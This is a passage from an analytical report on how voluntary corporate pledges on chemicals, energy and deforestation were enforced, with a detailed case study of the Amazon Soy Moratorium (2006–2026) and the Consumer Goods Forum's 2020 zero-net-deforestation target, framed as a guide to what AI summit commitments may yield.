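# Voluntary corporate pledges on climate, deforestation and online platforms: how they were enforced, and what that predicts for AI summit commitments

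## What counts as a voluntary pledge, and as enforcing one

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that a company makes, alone or with others, without being legally required to. Chemical companies made well-known pledges in the 1980s, after a series of major accidents. Since then, companies have promised to stop buying crops from cleared forest, to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and to curb disinformation and terrorist content online. In *The role of supply-chain initiatives in reducing deforestation*, Lambin, Gibbs and colleagues counted at least 760 public commitments on deforestation by 447 companies as of March 2017.

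*Beyond Training* (2026) describes self-regulation in AI as relying on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure, not on government action. Many of these older pledges relied on much the same things, which makes them a useful comparison for the commitments AI companies have made at international summits since 2023. Enough of the older pledges' deadlines have passed to show what became of them.

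### Four forms of pledge

Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, sorted pledges by how involved public authorities were. Lambin and colleagues instead sorted them into four forms, based on whether one company or many had made the promise and whether it only set a goal or also changed what companies did.

- A single company's target: Microsoft has said that it will be carbon negative by 2030.
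- A joint refusal to buy: under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, traders turned away soybeans grown on land cleared after a cut-off date.
- A certification scheme: the Forest Stewardship Council sets a standard for timber, and independent auditors check each year that certified producers meet it.
- A code negotiated with governments: in 1996 German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005, and the federal government held back two planned regulations in return.

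The last form also takes in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In practice the forms overlap. Lambin and colleagues report that in 2015 more than 85% of companies with deforestation commitments on palm oil, timber, soy or cattle relied on certification to identify compliant supplies. The forms also differ in who has the burden of proof. A joint refusal to buy treats every farm as compliant until someone shows a breach, so buyers can apply it to a whole region at once. Under certification, each farm has to prove that it meets the standard, so the scheme spreads only as fast as farms apply.

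Negotiated codes differ most in their legal force, and a pledge that a company makes voluntarily can still be legally binding. Nearly all of the German agreements in a 1998 sample were non-binding, because the constitution does not let the government sign such deals with industry. In the Netherlands 90% were binding, because each company that joined an agreement signed its own contract, which could be enforced in a civil court.

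### Why companies pledge

Voluntary pledges usually begin with pressure from campaigners. In the late 2000s, civil society groups pressed the big users of palm oil, soy, wood and beef to eliminate deforestation from their supply chains. Jopke and Schoneveld (2018), in *Corporate commitments to zero deforestation*, attribute the wave of forest pledges that followed to those campaigns. Companies with valuable brands had the most to lose. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, when no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott.

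Companies further up the supply chain face pressure from their customers. A plantation company with no public brand has little to fear from shoppers, but it may lose its market if its buyers will take only certified palm oil. Industry alliances in ten European countries agreed that by 2015 they would import only palm oil certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a body of companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The Belgian alliance reached 100% that year and the Dutch one 84%.

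Companies also make pledges to head off regulation, including regulation that begins in another country. In 1992 the German environment ministry was preparing rules on scrapped cars. French car makers feared that these rules would become the model for the whole European Union, so they made an agreement with the French environment ministry to pre-empt them. There is some experimental evidence that this tactic works. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded American voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. These experiments don't establish whether a legislature would drop a bill for the same reason.

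Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The most damaging event was an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. It told members to reduce waste, for instance, but let them decide by how much.

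The programme seems to have reassured investors. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and afterwards these losses were much smaller, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. The programme had not improved members' environmental performance. Similarly, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) found that companies with climate targets for 2020 received better environmental ratings and media treatment after announcing them. A company can therefore get much of the reward for a pledge before it has done anything to keep it.

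### Why pledges may fail

The cost of keeping a pledge often falls on someone who did not make it. Producers generally pay most of the cost of farming without clearing forest, and Lambin and colleagues note that certified goods fetch little or no price premium.

Shared benefits also encourage free riding. If an industry avoids a new law by cutting pollution, every company in it benefits, including any that cut nothing, so each company does best when the others make the effort. Börkey and Lévêque expected free riding to weaken agreements that set a target for a whole industry without penalties for individual companies, but they admitted that the scarce evidence did not support this. German industry had more than met its collective promise to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Conditions were unusually favorable, since substitutes cost the same and consumers were pushing for the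 change.

Many companies have also made pledges that their suppliers must carry out. Jopke and Schoneveld examined 50 influential companies with zero-deforestation pledges and found that almost three-quarters did not require suppliers to apply the same policy to their whole business. Without that requirement, a supplier could sell crops grown without deforestation to the company with the pledge and crops from newly cleared land to other buyers. Only half of the companies had committed to tracing goods back to the plantation.

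Finally, people and governments change. The executive who announces a target for 2050 will no longer be in the job to answer for it, and a successor may have other priorities. A government that once threatened to legislate can also lose interest. Börkey and Lévêque suggest that German industry was allowed an easy energy target because the government had raised taxes after reunification and cared more about sparing companies new costs. Dutch chemical companies accepted demanding targets from a government that would most likely have imposed them by regulation otherwise.

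### Who can make a breach costly

Enforcement means penalizing a company in any way for breaking its pledge. Six groups can do this: buyers, fellow signatories, investors, courts, regulators and the public. A monitoring report does not count as enforcement, though it may lead one of these groups to act.

Buyers can enforce a pledge by refusing to buy from suppliers that violate its terms. Slaughterhouses that handle a third of the cattle killed in the Brazilian state of Pará stopped buying from ranches that had cleared forest after 2009. The ranches lost those buyers, but a slaughterhouse that broke its own promise would face a comparable loss only if supermarkets and tanneries stopped buying from it.

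Fellow signatories can expel a member but rarely want to. When King and Lenox wrote, around 2000, the American chemical association had never expelled a company for neglecting Responsible Care, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits the penalties that rivals may agree to impose on one another. In 1992, Denmark created a framework that left trade associations to police agreements, but associations exist to serve their members and were reluctant to punish them. The framework produced a single agreement, on car batteries.

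Investors can sell their shares or vote against management. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders after 88 companies missed their 2020 emissions targets.

Courts can act even on a promise that has no legal force. In Canada, a company's Responsible Care commitments could count against it in a lawsuit over pollution. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) treats a company as misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct but breaks the code, and this could sway an average customer's decision. The current text (European Union, 2026) defines a code of conduct as "an agreement or set of rules not imposed by law", which fits a voluntary pledge. But the rule covers only firm, verifiable commitments, so a vague promise carries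 less legal risk than a precise one.

That gap has narrowed for environmental claims. New EU rules against greenwashing have applied since 27 September 2026 (European Commission, *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition*, 2026). Ireland's Department of Enterprise tells businesses that a claim such as "carbon neutrality by 2030" now needs verifiable commitments, a plan with measurable targets and independent verification.

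Regulators have the strongest enforcement powers when a pledge replaces a tax or a licence condition. In the 1990s Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a discount on its carbon tax if they promised to make the energy savings that an independent audit had identified. A company that broke the promise owed the full tax and had to repay the discount it had already received, a penalty more certain and easier to calculate than those in most voluntary schemes.

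The public can boycott a company, complain about it or vote for stricter laws, but only if it hears that the company broke its pledge. The media covered only three of the 88 missed targets that Jiang and colleagues studied.

### What can become of a pledge

A pledge can meet one of six fates.

| Fate | What happens |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company does what it promised by the date it set. |
| Missed openly | The company falls short and says so. |
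| Lapsed in silence | The company stops reporting on the target, before or at the deadline, without saying whether it met it. |
| Rewritten | The company changes the goal, the measure or the date and presents the result as the same pledge. |
| Abandoned | The company announces that it no longer holds to the promise, or leaves the group that made it. |
| Absorbed into law | A law or licence makes the promised conduct compulsory. |

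Companies often stop reporting on their targets. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 and found that 633 had met them, 88 had failed and 320 had stopped reporting. Companies that stopped reporting did not necessarily miss their targets. Among those whose own emissions figures let the researchers work out the result, about 63% would have missed the target and more than a third would have met it.

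A company can also let a target lapse while setting new ones. The Finnish airline Finnair had a target for 2020, but *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target when the year came. By then the airline had set new goals for 2025 and 2045, which did not settle whether it had met the old one.

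A voluntary pledge can be meant from the start to be absorbed into law. Dutch authorities wrote the targets from their agreements with industry into the operating licences of individual factories. The AI companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

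### Keeping a pledge and having an effect

A company can keep a pledge even if the pledge changes nothing it does. For example, a hypothetical cement maker emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and promises to cut this by 20% within ten years. Ten years later it emits 75,000 tonnes, beating its target. But one of its kilns was already worn out when it made the promise, and replacing it with a more efficient one would have cut emissions to 78,000 tonnes anyway, enough to meet the target. The 78,000 tonnes is the counterfactual, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the pledge. The pledge therefore accounts for only 3,000 tonnes of the 25,000-tonne cut.

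Suppose the company achieved 2,000 tonnes of that 3,000-tonne reduction by closing a production line and buying the same material from another firm, whose emissions rose by 2,000 tonnes. Total emissions then fell by only 1,000 tonnes. This is leakage, in which harm moves to places, products or firms outside the pledge instead of stopping.

Nobody can observe the figure of 78,000 directly, so a researcher might compare companies that signed with companies that did not. Suppose five cement makers with worn-out kilns sign the pledge and five with new kilns stay out. The signatories cut their emissions by 25% and the others by 10%, but the signatories would have cut 22% without the pledge, so it accounts for only three of the 15 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap comes from self-selection, which arises when the companies that choose to join already differ from the others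 in ways that affect the result.

Critics of the German energy agreement pointed out that industry's energy efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year between 1970 and 1993, while the agreement called for only 1.2% a year, so industry could meet the target while improving more slowly than before. Plantation companies that joined the RSPO tended to certify land with little forest left. By 2014, the Brazilian meatpackers' agreements had made no average difference to forest cover around the slaughterhouses that signed, because clearing had shifted to nearby properties.

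Self-selection can also bring in the worse performers. King and Lenox found that the companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the years studied, which a trade association could have presented as a success. Yet members improved no faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They also noted that non-members began to improve faster after the programme started, and that it may have drawn outside attention to them. If so, the programme had an effect that a comparison of members with non-members would hide.

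A company that misses its target may still have achieved a lot. If the cement maker had promised a 40% cut and managed 35%, it would have failed publicly but done far more than it did by keeping its easy promise.

The counterfactual is hardest to settle for pledges that companies made to avoid a law. The German energy agreement covered about 70% of industry's energy use, while the taxes or regulations that might have taken its place would have covered all of it. Such an agreement may look mildly useful compared with no policy but harmful compared with the law it displaced. The second comparison is valid only if the law would otherwise have passed, and people can disagree about that for decades. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which drew on new case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable".

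Selection also affects which pledges people study. The cases compared here are prominent pledges with long public records, not a random sample, because a small promise that no journalist or NGO followed leaves little to examine. The share of these pledges that held therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all corporate pledges that hold.

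## The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2026

Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which began in 2006, companies that handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon jointly promised not to buy or finance soy from newly cleared land. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, call it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy companies have ever implemented. Most of the traders left in January 2026, after Brazilian states withdrew tax benefits from participating companies.

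### From a boycott threat to a standing rule

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, ADM, Bunge and Cargill, to the loss of millions of hectares of Amazon forest and called on them to leave the region. *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign nearly set off a wide boycott of Amazon soy, especially in Europe. By July two trade associations, Abiove for oilseed processors and Anec for grain exporters, had announced that their members would stop buying soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006. The ban was to last two years.

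The members then renewed the moratorium every year or two. They saw it as a stopgap until the government could enforce the Forest Code, which limits how much of their land owners may clear. At one point they planned to end it in May 2016, but that year all parties agreed to continue it indefinitely, until public enforcement was good enough to replace it.

The parties also moved the cut-off date to 22 July 2008, the date Brazil used in its 2012 revision of the Forest Code to separate established farmland from newer clearings. This gave farmers a single date to remember, but it also readmitted soy from land cleared in the two years after the old date.

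After that the date did not change, so land cleared in 2009 was still off limits for soy in 2025. Under the Forest Code, by contrast, owners can often bring illegally cleared land into compliance later. Rausch and colleagues think this difference did much to discourage people from buying or clearing forest in the hope of growing soy there. They oppose moving the date to 2020 to match the EU's deforestation law because landowners would then expect further amnesties.

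### How the traders enforced it

A working group of traders, NGOs and government agencies ran the moratorium. Its yearly check relied heavily on data the government was already collecting. Agrosatélite's *Soy Moratorium*, the monitoring report for the 2020/21 crop, describes the mapping in detail.

1. Analysts mapped all the soy in the Amazon biome, the part of Brazil where rainforest naturally grows. They found 5.85 million hectares and selected the 109 municipalities with more than about 5,000 hectares each, which together held 98% of the total.
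2. They laid this map over PRODES, the satellite programme with which Brazil's space research institute has tracked Amazon deforestation since 1988. PRODES gave them the outline of each cleared patch and the year of clearing. They kept patches cleared after the cut-off date that covered at least 25 hectares, counting adjoining patches as one.
3. Interpreters examined each patch in up to 20 satellite images to see whether soy was growing on it.
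4. The working group matched the patches to farms, mainly through the CAR, a public register in which landowners record the boundaries of their properties.
5. It then drew up a list of farms in violation, which traders had to consult before buying from a farm.

Traders refused all the soy from a listed farm, not just the soy grown on newly cleared land. In Mato Grosso, the largest soy state, about 191,000 hectares of soy that violated the moratorium in the 2022/23 crop put about 614,000 hectares off limits, according to Abiove's *Autorizações de Supressão da Vegetação em áreas da Moratória da Soja 2023*. Farmers could still sell to cooperatives and smaller traders outside the moratorium, but Rajão and colleagues report that these usually paid less.

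The rules did not cover all forest clearing. The working group did not monitor patches under 25 hectares, land-reform settlements, indigenous lands or conservation areas. A soy farmer could also clear forest for cattle on another part of the farm without violating the pact. By 2014, forest had been cleared illegally on at least 627 soy properties in Mato Grosso while the pact was in force, but the traders had excluded only 115.

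Almost all Amazon soy continued to meet the rule, but violations grew over time. Agrosatélite found 47,365 hectares of non-compliant soy in the 2016/17 crop and 147,112 hectares in 2020/21, or 2.5% of all soy in the biome. By 2022/23 the figure had reached 250,000 hectares. Part of the increase came from expanded monitoring, because newly cleared land was added to the monitored area every year and the number of monitored municipalities rose from 89 to 124. But clearing in the 109 municipalities covered by the 2020/21 report was also higher in 2019 and 2020 than in any other year since the cut-off date.

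The list put pressure on farmers, but the pressure on traders came mostly from their customers. Rausch and colleagues say companies joined partly to protect their reputations and their access to markets where buyers were asking for more and more proof of sustainability.

### How much forest it saved

In the two years before the pact, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and partner institutions reported in *Science* in 2015 that this share had fallen to about 1% by 2014, even though farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime. The share stayed low, and Rajão and colleagues put it at 4% of the 6 million hectares of soy that farmers added between 2008 and 2024, or about 240,000 hectares.

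Those figures show that the traders and most farmers kept to the rule, but not how much forest it saved. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was falling anyway, from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,500 in 2012, while the government stepped up enforcement and created new reserves. Soy farmers could also have taken over old pasture and pushed ranchers to clear forest elsewhere, and the soy figures would not include that clearing.

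In 2020 a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison estimated in *Nature Food* how much deforestation would have occurred without the pact. Their triple-difference design compared changes in clearing over time between the Amazon biome, where the pact applied, and the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where it did not. It also compared land suited to growing soy with land that was not. If the pact worked, clearing should have fallen most on land that was both in the Amazon and suited to soy.

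The main comparison used only the part of the Cerrado that lies within the Legal Amazon, an administrative region where many of the government's forest policies also applied. In the Amazon, the share of remaining soy-suitable forest cleared each year fell from 3.2% before the pact to 1.1% afterwards, a drop of 2.1 percentage points. In this part of the Cerrado, it fell from 2.7% to about 1.3%, a drop of about 1.4 points. The Amazon rate fell by about 0.7 points more.

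Some of that gap could have come from a general crackdown in the Amazon unrelated to soy. The researchers checked this on land unsuited to soy, where clearing had fallen by only 0.13 points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado, a difference that could easily be chance. Subtracting that difference from the gap leaves roughly 0.57 points. When they fitted all the comparisons in one model, allowing for differences between municipalities and for changes in each state from year to year, they estimated a somewhat larger effect of 0.66 ± 0.32 percentage points a year.

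A 0.66-point cut in the annual clearing rate adds up because it applies to a large forest every year for a decade. Adding 0.66 to the actual rate of 1.1% gives about 1.8% a year without the pact, so the pact cut clearing by somewhat more than a third. The researchers' year-by-year calculation gives a reduction of 35% ± 16%, or 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of forest, between 2006 and 2016. That implies people cleared about 33,000 square kilometres instead of about 51,000.

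The saving could have been anywhere from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres. The pact accounts for only a quarter of the fall in clearing on soy-suitable Amazon land since the early 2000s.

### Where monitoring made the difference

The same team split its results for soy-suitable land in Mato Grosso and Pará by whether the working group monitored the area and whether the property was registered in the CAR.

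| Land | Change in yearly clearing rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Under the pact, neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Registered in the CAR, but outside the pact's reach | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Under the pact and registered | −1.15 |
| Under the pact and monitored | −1.14 |
| Under the pact, monitored and registered | −1.53 |

The traders had made the same promise across the whole biome, but it had no detectable effect where nobody could connect a clearing to a farm. Registration did nothing by itself either, because it made owners identifiable but gave nobody a reason to punish them.

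The working group monitored the municipalities with the most soy, where farmers probably had the most to lose by being shut out, so some of the difference may come from the places rather than the monitoring. Still, the pattern fits how the pact was supposed to work. It also shows how much the traders depended on the state for deforestation maps and the property register. Companies trying the same thing in a country without such records would have had to build them first.

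### Did the clearing move to the Cerrado?

The pact did not cover the Cerrado, and farmers there kept converting native vegetation. Between 2007 and 2013, 11% to 23% of each year's new soy in the Cerrado replaced native vegetation. In the eastern Cerrado, the region's newest farming frontier, the share was nearly 40% over the whole period. The Cerrado's soy area grew from 15.5 million hectares in the 2013/14 crop to 23.2 million in 2022/23, according to Abiove.

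None of this proves leakage, because farmers might have expanded in the Cerrado just as fast without the pact. The 2020 team looked for more direct signs. If the pact had pushed soy farmers over the boundary, clearing should have risen most on soy-suitable land just across it. They found no such rise compared with land further away. They also did not find that farmers had moved into the unmonitored parts of the Amazon, or that soy farmers there had cleared more land for other uses.

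The team could not rule out leakage over longer distances, into the far Cerrado or other countries. Leakage into the nearby Cerrado would also have distorted the main estimate, because that region was the comparison group. If the pact had raised clearing there by 0.1 percentage points a year, the comparison would have counted that increase as forest saved in the Amazon, when the pact had only moved the clearing. Rausch and colleagues accept some evidence that pressure shifted to places like the Cerrado, but they think the pact still did a lot of good.

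The finding that the pact saved Amazon forest is therefore fairly solid, but its effect on clearing across Brazil or worldwide is much less certain.

### The case against the pact

Farmers' main complaint was that the pact punished them for clearing land legally. The Forest Code generally makes landowners in the Amazon keep 80% of a property as forest and lets them clear the other 20%. The traders refused soy grown on any of that 20% if it was cleared after July 2008. Macia (2026) reports in *Moratória da soja* that Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, argued that this hurt small and medium-sized producers most. Rodrigo Bressane, a lawyer for Mato Grosso's farm federation, told AgriBrasilis that farmers bore the consequences of the rules but had never had a proper say in them (*Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code*, 2026).

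The growers also called the pact a cartel, because competitors who together bought most of the crop had agreed on whom to refuse instead of each choosing its own suppliers. According to Mongabay's *Brazil soy deal that curbs Amazon deforestation to be suspended in 2026* (2025), farm groups also accused the companies of sharing information about growers, which Abiove denied. Others said that foreign multinationals should not set stricter land-use rules than Brazil's own legislature.

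State governments argued on economic grounds. Mato Grosso told the Supreme Court (STF) that its poorer Amazon municipalities were losing the use of productive land, according to a vote in the case, the STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*. UkrAgroConsult's *Brazil’s Supreme Court allowed to overturn ‘soy moratorium’ in Amazon forests* reports that lobby groups put the cost to the state at 20 billion reais ($3.3 billion). Aprosoja also promoted a study that concluded the pact had not reduced deforestation at all. Barros (2026) reports in *estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* that academics and environmentalists disputed the study.

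Rausch and colleagues reply that the pact cost soy farmers very little. Most of the clearing it penalised was also illegal under the Forest Code. They estimate that ending the pact makes about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared, soy-suitable land eligible, mostly on properties that don't currently grow soy. Existing soy farms had 1.7 million hectares of eligible land to expand onto, enough to increase the soy area by nearly 20% without further clearing. Farmers in areas covered by the pact also received about the same average price as those in nearby areas outside it, which counts against the claim that traders used the pact to hold prices down.

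The point about prices is one of the weaker ones, because an average can hide losses to a few sellers. About 5% of soy properties were on the list, and if only they had to accept less, the average would hardly move. The objection that competitors had agreed to boycott certain suppliers also doesn't depend on prices, since such an agreement can be a problem under competition law even if prices stay normal.

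Estimates of the amount of forest that soy farmers could still have cleared legally also vary widely. Rausch and colleagues put it at about 60,000 hectares. Rajão and colleagues count 835,000 hectares of native vegetation beyond the legal minimum on properties with at least one hectare of soy, and the authorities could potentially allow owners to clear it. If the second figure is closer, farmers had rather more to give up under the pact.

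Past clearing was also less clearly illegal than the pact's defenders suggest. Rajão and colleagues cite Abiove as finding that 97% of the deforestation on blocked farms was unauthorised. In Abiove's own study of 2,168 listed properties in Mato Grosso, 77.5% had no clearing permit for the offending land, 18.3% had permits covering more than three-quarters of it, and 2.3% had permits covering all of it. The farmers' complaint therefore seems to have had some basis for roughly a fifth of the listed farms. The study did not check whether the permits came before the clearing, so the true share may be lower.

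The pact lowered the value of forest that owners hoped to sell as future soy land. Rausch and colleagues suspect that these hopes drove much of the opposition to the pact.

### How the states made the pledge expensive

In 2024 Mato Grosso and Rondônia passed laws denying tax benefits and grants of public land to companies in agreements that restrict farming more than the law requires. Mato Grosso later told the Supreme Court that its law left companies free to join such agreements and only set conditions for state support. But the law's sponsor, the state deputy Paulo Araújo, had said it was meant to make companies in such agreements face legal consequences.

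A preliminary audit found that grain traders had received about 4.7 billion reais in tax incentives between 2019 and 2024, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Major soybean traders may exit Amazon protection pact to preserve tax benefits*. ADM and Bunge got about 1.5 billion each, or roughly 250 million reais a year. Under these laws, traders stood to lose money by keeping their pledge, the reverse of how enforcement normally works.

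Left-wing parties challenged the laws in the Supreme Court. On 26 December 2024, days before the Mato Grosso law was to take effect, Justice Flávio Dino suspended it. On 28 April 2025 he partly reversed the suspension and let the ban on benefits apply from 1 January 2026 (Fachin, 2025, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*), which gave the traders eight months to decide.

CADE, Brazil's antitrust agency, took up the cartel complaint. In August 2025 its general superintendent gave the traders ten days to suspend the pact or face fines. Cruz's *After the Moratorium* (2025) reports that CADE also opened an investigation into Abiove, Anec and major traders. A week later, a federal judge blocked the suspension order at Abiove's request, according to The Dairy Site's *Brazil judge blocks suspension of Amazon soy pact*. On 30 September CADE's council let the pact continue until the end of the year to give companies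 and government agencies time to reach an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025).

In November, Dino halted all court and administrative cases about the pact nationwide, including the CADE case (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025). By January 2026, therefore, the tax law was the most immediate threat to the traders. Antitrust concerns have also put pressure on climate alliances in finance, but here they probably affected the timing less than the loss of tax benefits did.

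Mato Grosso published its rules for applying the law on 30 December. Tridge's *Soybean moratorium* (2026) reports that the state's soy growers had set up their own monitoring system to catch companies that covertly continued to follow the pact.

On 5 January 2026, Mato Grosso's governor announced that Abiove and major traders were leaving the pact. Abiove confirmed only that it had "initiated talks" to exit (The Dairy Site, *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact*, 2026). The same day, about two-thirds of the participants were missing from the pact's website (UkrAgroConsult, *Major Brazilian grain traders exit Amazon conservation pact*). No participant formally declared the pact over, but a senior environment ministry official told reporters that it "has come to an end" (NewsNation, *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*). The federal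 government had supported the pact throughout the dispute but had no authority over the states' tax benefits.

Fourteen large European companies, including the supermarket chains Lidl and Aldi, objected and said they would stop buying soy products they could not fully trace, according to DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026). A similar threat had been enough to create the pact in 2006, but by 2026 Europe was no longer the main customer. Rajão and colleagues give China as the largest destination for Amazon soy, with 30%, against 19% for the EU.

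### The ruling of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court held that the pact was constitutional and ordered CADE to close its proceedings, including those seeking compensation (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). But it also let the states go on withholding tax benefits and land from companies that take part.

Dino, whose opinion prevailed, called this a balance in which companies may buy soy from whomever they like and states need not subsidise them. Edson Fachin, the court's president, agreed that the pact was lawful but thought that a state should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three other justices would have left CADE to decide whether the pact was legal. The court required the states to give notice before withdrawing benefits, either 90 days or until the following year depending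 on the case (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*).

The ruling removed the legal risk of belonging to the pact but not the financial cost. No trader is known to have rejoined since. Abiove welcomed the decision but referred to the pact in the past tense, the Associated Press (2026) noted, while Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any agreement that revived the pact's restrictions. Bressane pointed out in AgriBrasilis that the losing side could still appeal to the same court, and that the ruling might not protect everything participants do in future.

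### What may follow

Rausch and colleagues project that without the moratorium, people will clear an extra 1.4 ± 0.67 million hectares of Amazon forest over the next decade. That would release about 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly as much as Canada emits in a year.

This projection starts from the 2020 study's estimate of how much the pact slowed clearing and assumes that ending the pact will undo the effect, so any error in that estimate carries over into the projection. Rausch and one co-author had also worked on both the 2015 and the 2020 studies. The projection leaves out recent changes, such as the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon.

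The authors also have ties to NGOs that defended the pact. WWF-Switzerland helped fund the research, and the authors disclose that WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil sat on the pact's working group and submitted arguments to the Supreme Court in favour of the pact. The authors have published their data and code, so others can check the calculation, but nobody will be able to test the forecast for several years.

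Some of the traders' other promises remain. Since 2021 ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Louis Dreyfus, Amaggi and COFCO have each pledged to end all deforestation in their supply chains, starting in 2025 or 2026, according to a Reuters analysis in Air Freight News. As written, these pledges go further than the pact, which covered only soy in the Amazon. But each company now has to decide what counts as deforestation and which farms to refuse. Abiove told DW that it would follow the Forest Code, which allows some clearing.

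Federal prosecutors run another scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, which aims to keep illegally produced soy out of the supply chain. So far it operates only in the state of Pará, and companies commission their own audits, which cover a sample of their purchases. Rausch and colleagues would keep it as an addition to a common zero-deforestation rule. They worry that without such a rule the market will split, with careful buyers buying soy from old farmland and everyone else buying it from newly cleared land nearby.

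## The Consumer Goods Forum's zero net deforestation target for 2020

In 2010, four years after the soy traders' pact, the board of the Consumer Goods Forum set a broader target. The Forum is an industry body of some 400 retailers and manufacturers, and its board pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. Members missed the target, and 17 of them began a new programme in 2020 without a deadline.

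### What the board resolved

The Forum announced its pledge on 29 November 2010, the first day of the UN climate summit in Cancún. The Consumer Goods Forum's *Retailers and manufacturers to halt deforestation practices and phase out climate-damaging refrigerants* (2010) lists the goods covered as soya, palm oil, beef, and paper and board. Terry Leahy of Tesco and Paul Polman of Unilever, who led the Forum's sustainability work, were confident that prices would not rise for consumers, because they expected sustainable farming to raise yields and cut costs.

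The resolution, reprinted in the Consumer Goods Forum's *CGF Resolutions & Commitments* (2017), is only four sentences long. The board pledged to "mobilise resources within our respective businesses to help achieve" the goal. Under a strict reading, a company could keep that promise by spending some money on the problem, whatever happened to the forests. But the Forum encouraged a stronger reading in a post on its website, which stated that the resolution committed members to achieving zero net deforestation in their key supply chains. NGOs judged members by that standard.

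The resolution set no common cut-off date, whereas the soy traders had one from the start. It also provided for no monitoring or penalty. The board promised to develop "specific, time bound and cost effective action plans" for each commodity later.

The board later tightened its pledge on refrigerants but left the wording of the forest resolution unchanged. In 2010 it had also promised to begin phasing out HFCs, gases that strongly warm the climate. In 2016 it replaced that promise with a resolution under which member companies would set their own targets, regularly publish their progress and, where the market allowed, immediately stop installing new equipment that used HFCs. Refrigeration was an easier problem because the equipment was in members' own shops and warehouses, while the forests were often several suppliers away.

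### What "net" allows

Zero net deforestation means that the total area of forest does not shrink. If one company clears 1,000 hectares of rainforest and another plants 1,000 hectares of trees, net deforestation is zero, even though the young trees may store much less carbon and support much less wildlife for decades. A target of zero gross deforestation would rule out the clearing itself.

The resolution did not specify whether net deforestation should be calculated for the whole world, each country or only the land that supplied members. A food manufacturer also has no obvious way to count trees planted by others against forest cleared by its suppliers. Nestlé instead reported a more useful figure, the share of its main ingredients that it had verified as deforestation-free.

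### How the deadline approached

The board reaffirmed the pledge in 2014 and called for more help from governments, commodity traders and financiers. Endorsers of the New York Declaration on Forests, a voluntary statement issued later that year, aimed to halve deforestation by 2020 and end it by 2030. Companies that signed promised to remove deforestation from their supply chains by 2020. Jopke and Schoneveld counted 190 endorsing organisations, including 57 transnational companies.

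By 2019 it was clear that the Forum's members would miss the target. *Consumer goods sector's 2020 deforestation goal 'impossible' to meet, CDP warns* (Holder) describes an analysis of 22 consumer goods companies by CDP, an investor-backed environmental non-profit. Only three of the companies had sustainability certificates for all their palm oil, and only one for all its timber. Certification is an imperfect measure of deforestation, but these companies had mainly relied on it, and few had finished applying it.

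Greenpeace asked consumer goods companies to show that their supplies were deforestation-free, and none could, according to Global Canopy's *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019). Some still had suppliers linked to deforestation. Others could not be sure where their supplies came from, so they could not rule out that they were buying from cleared land.

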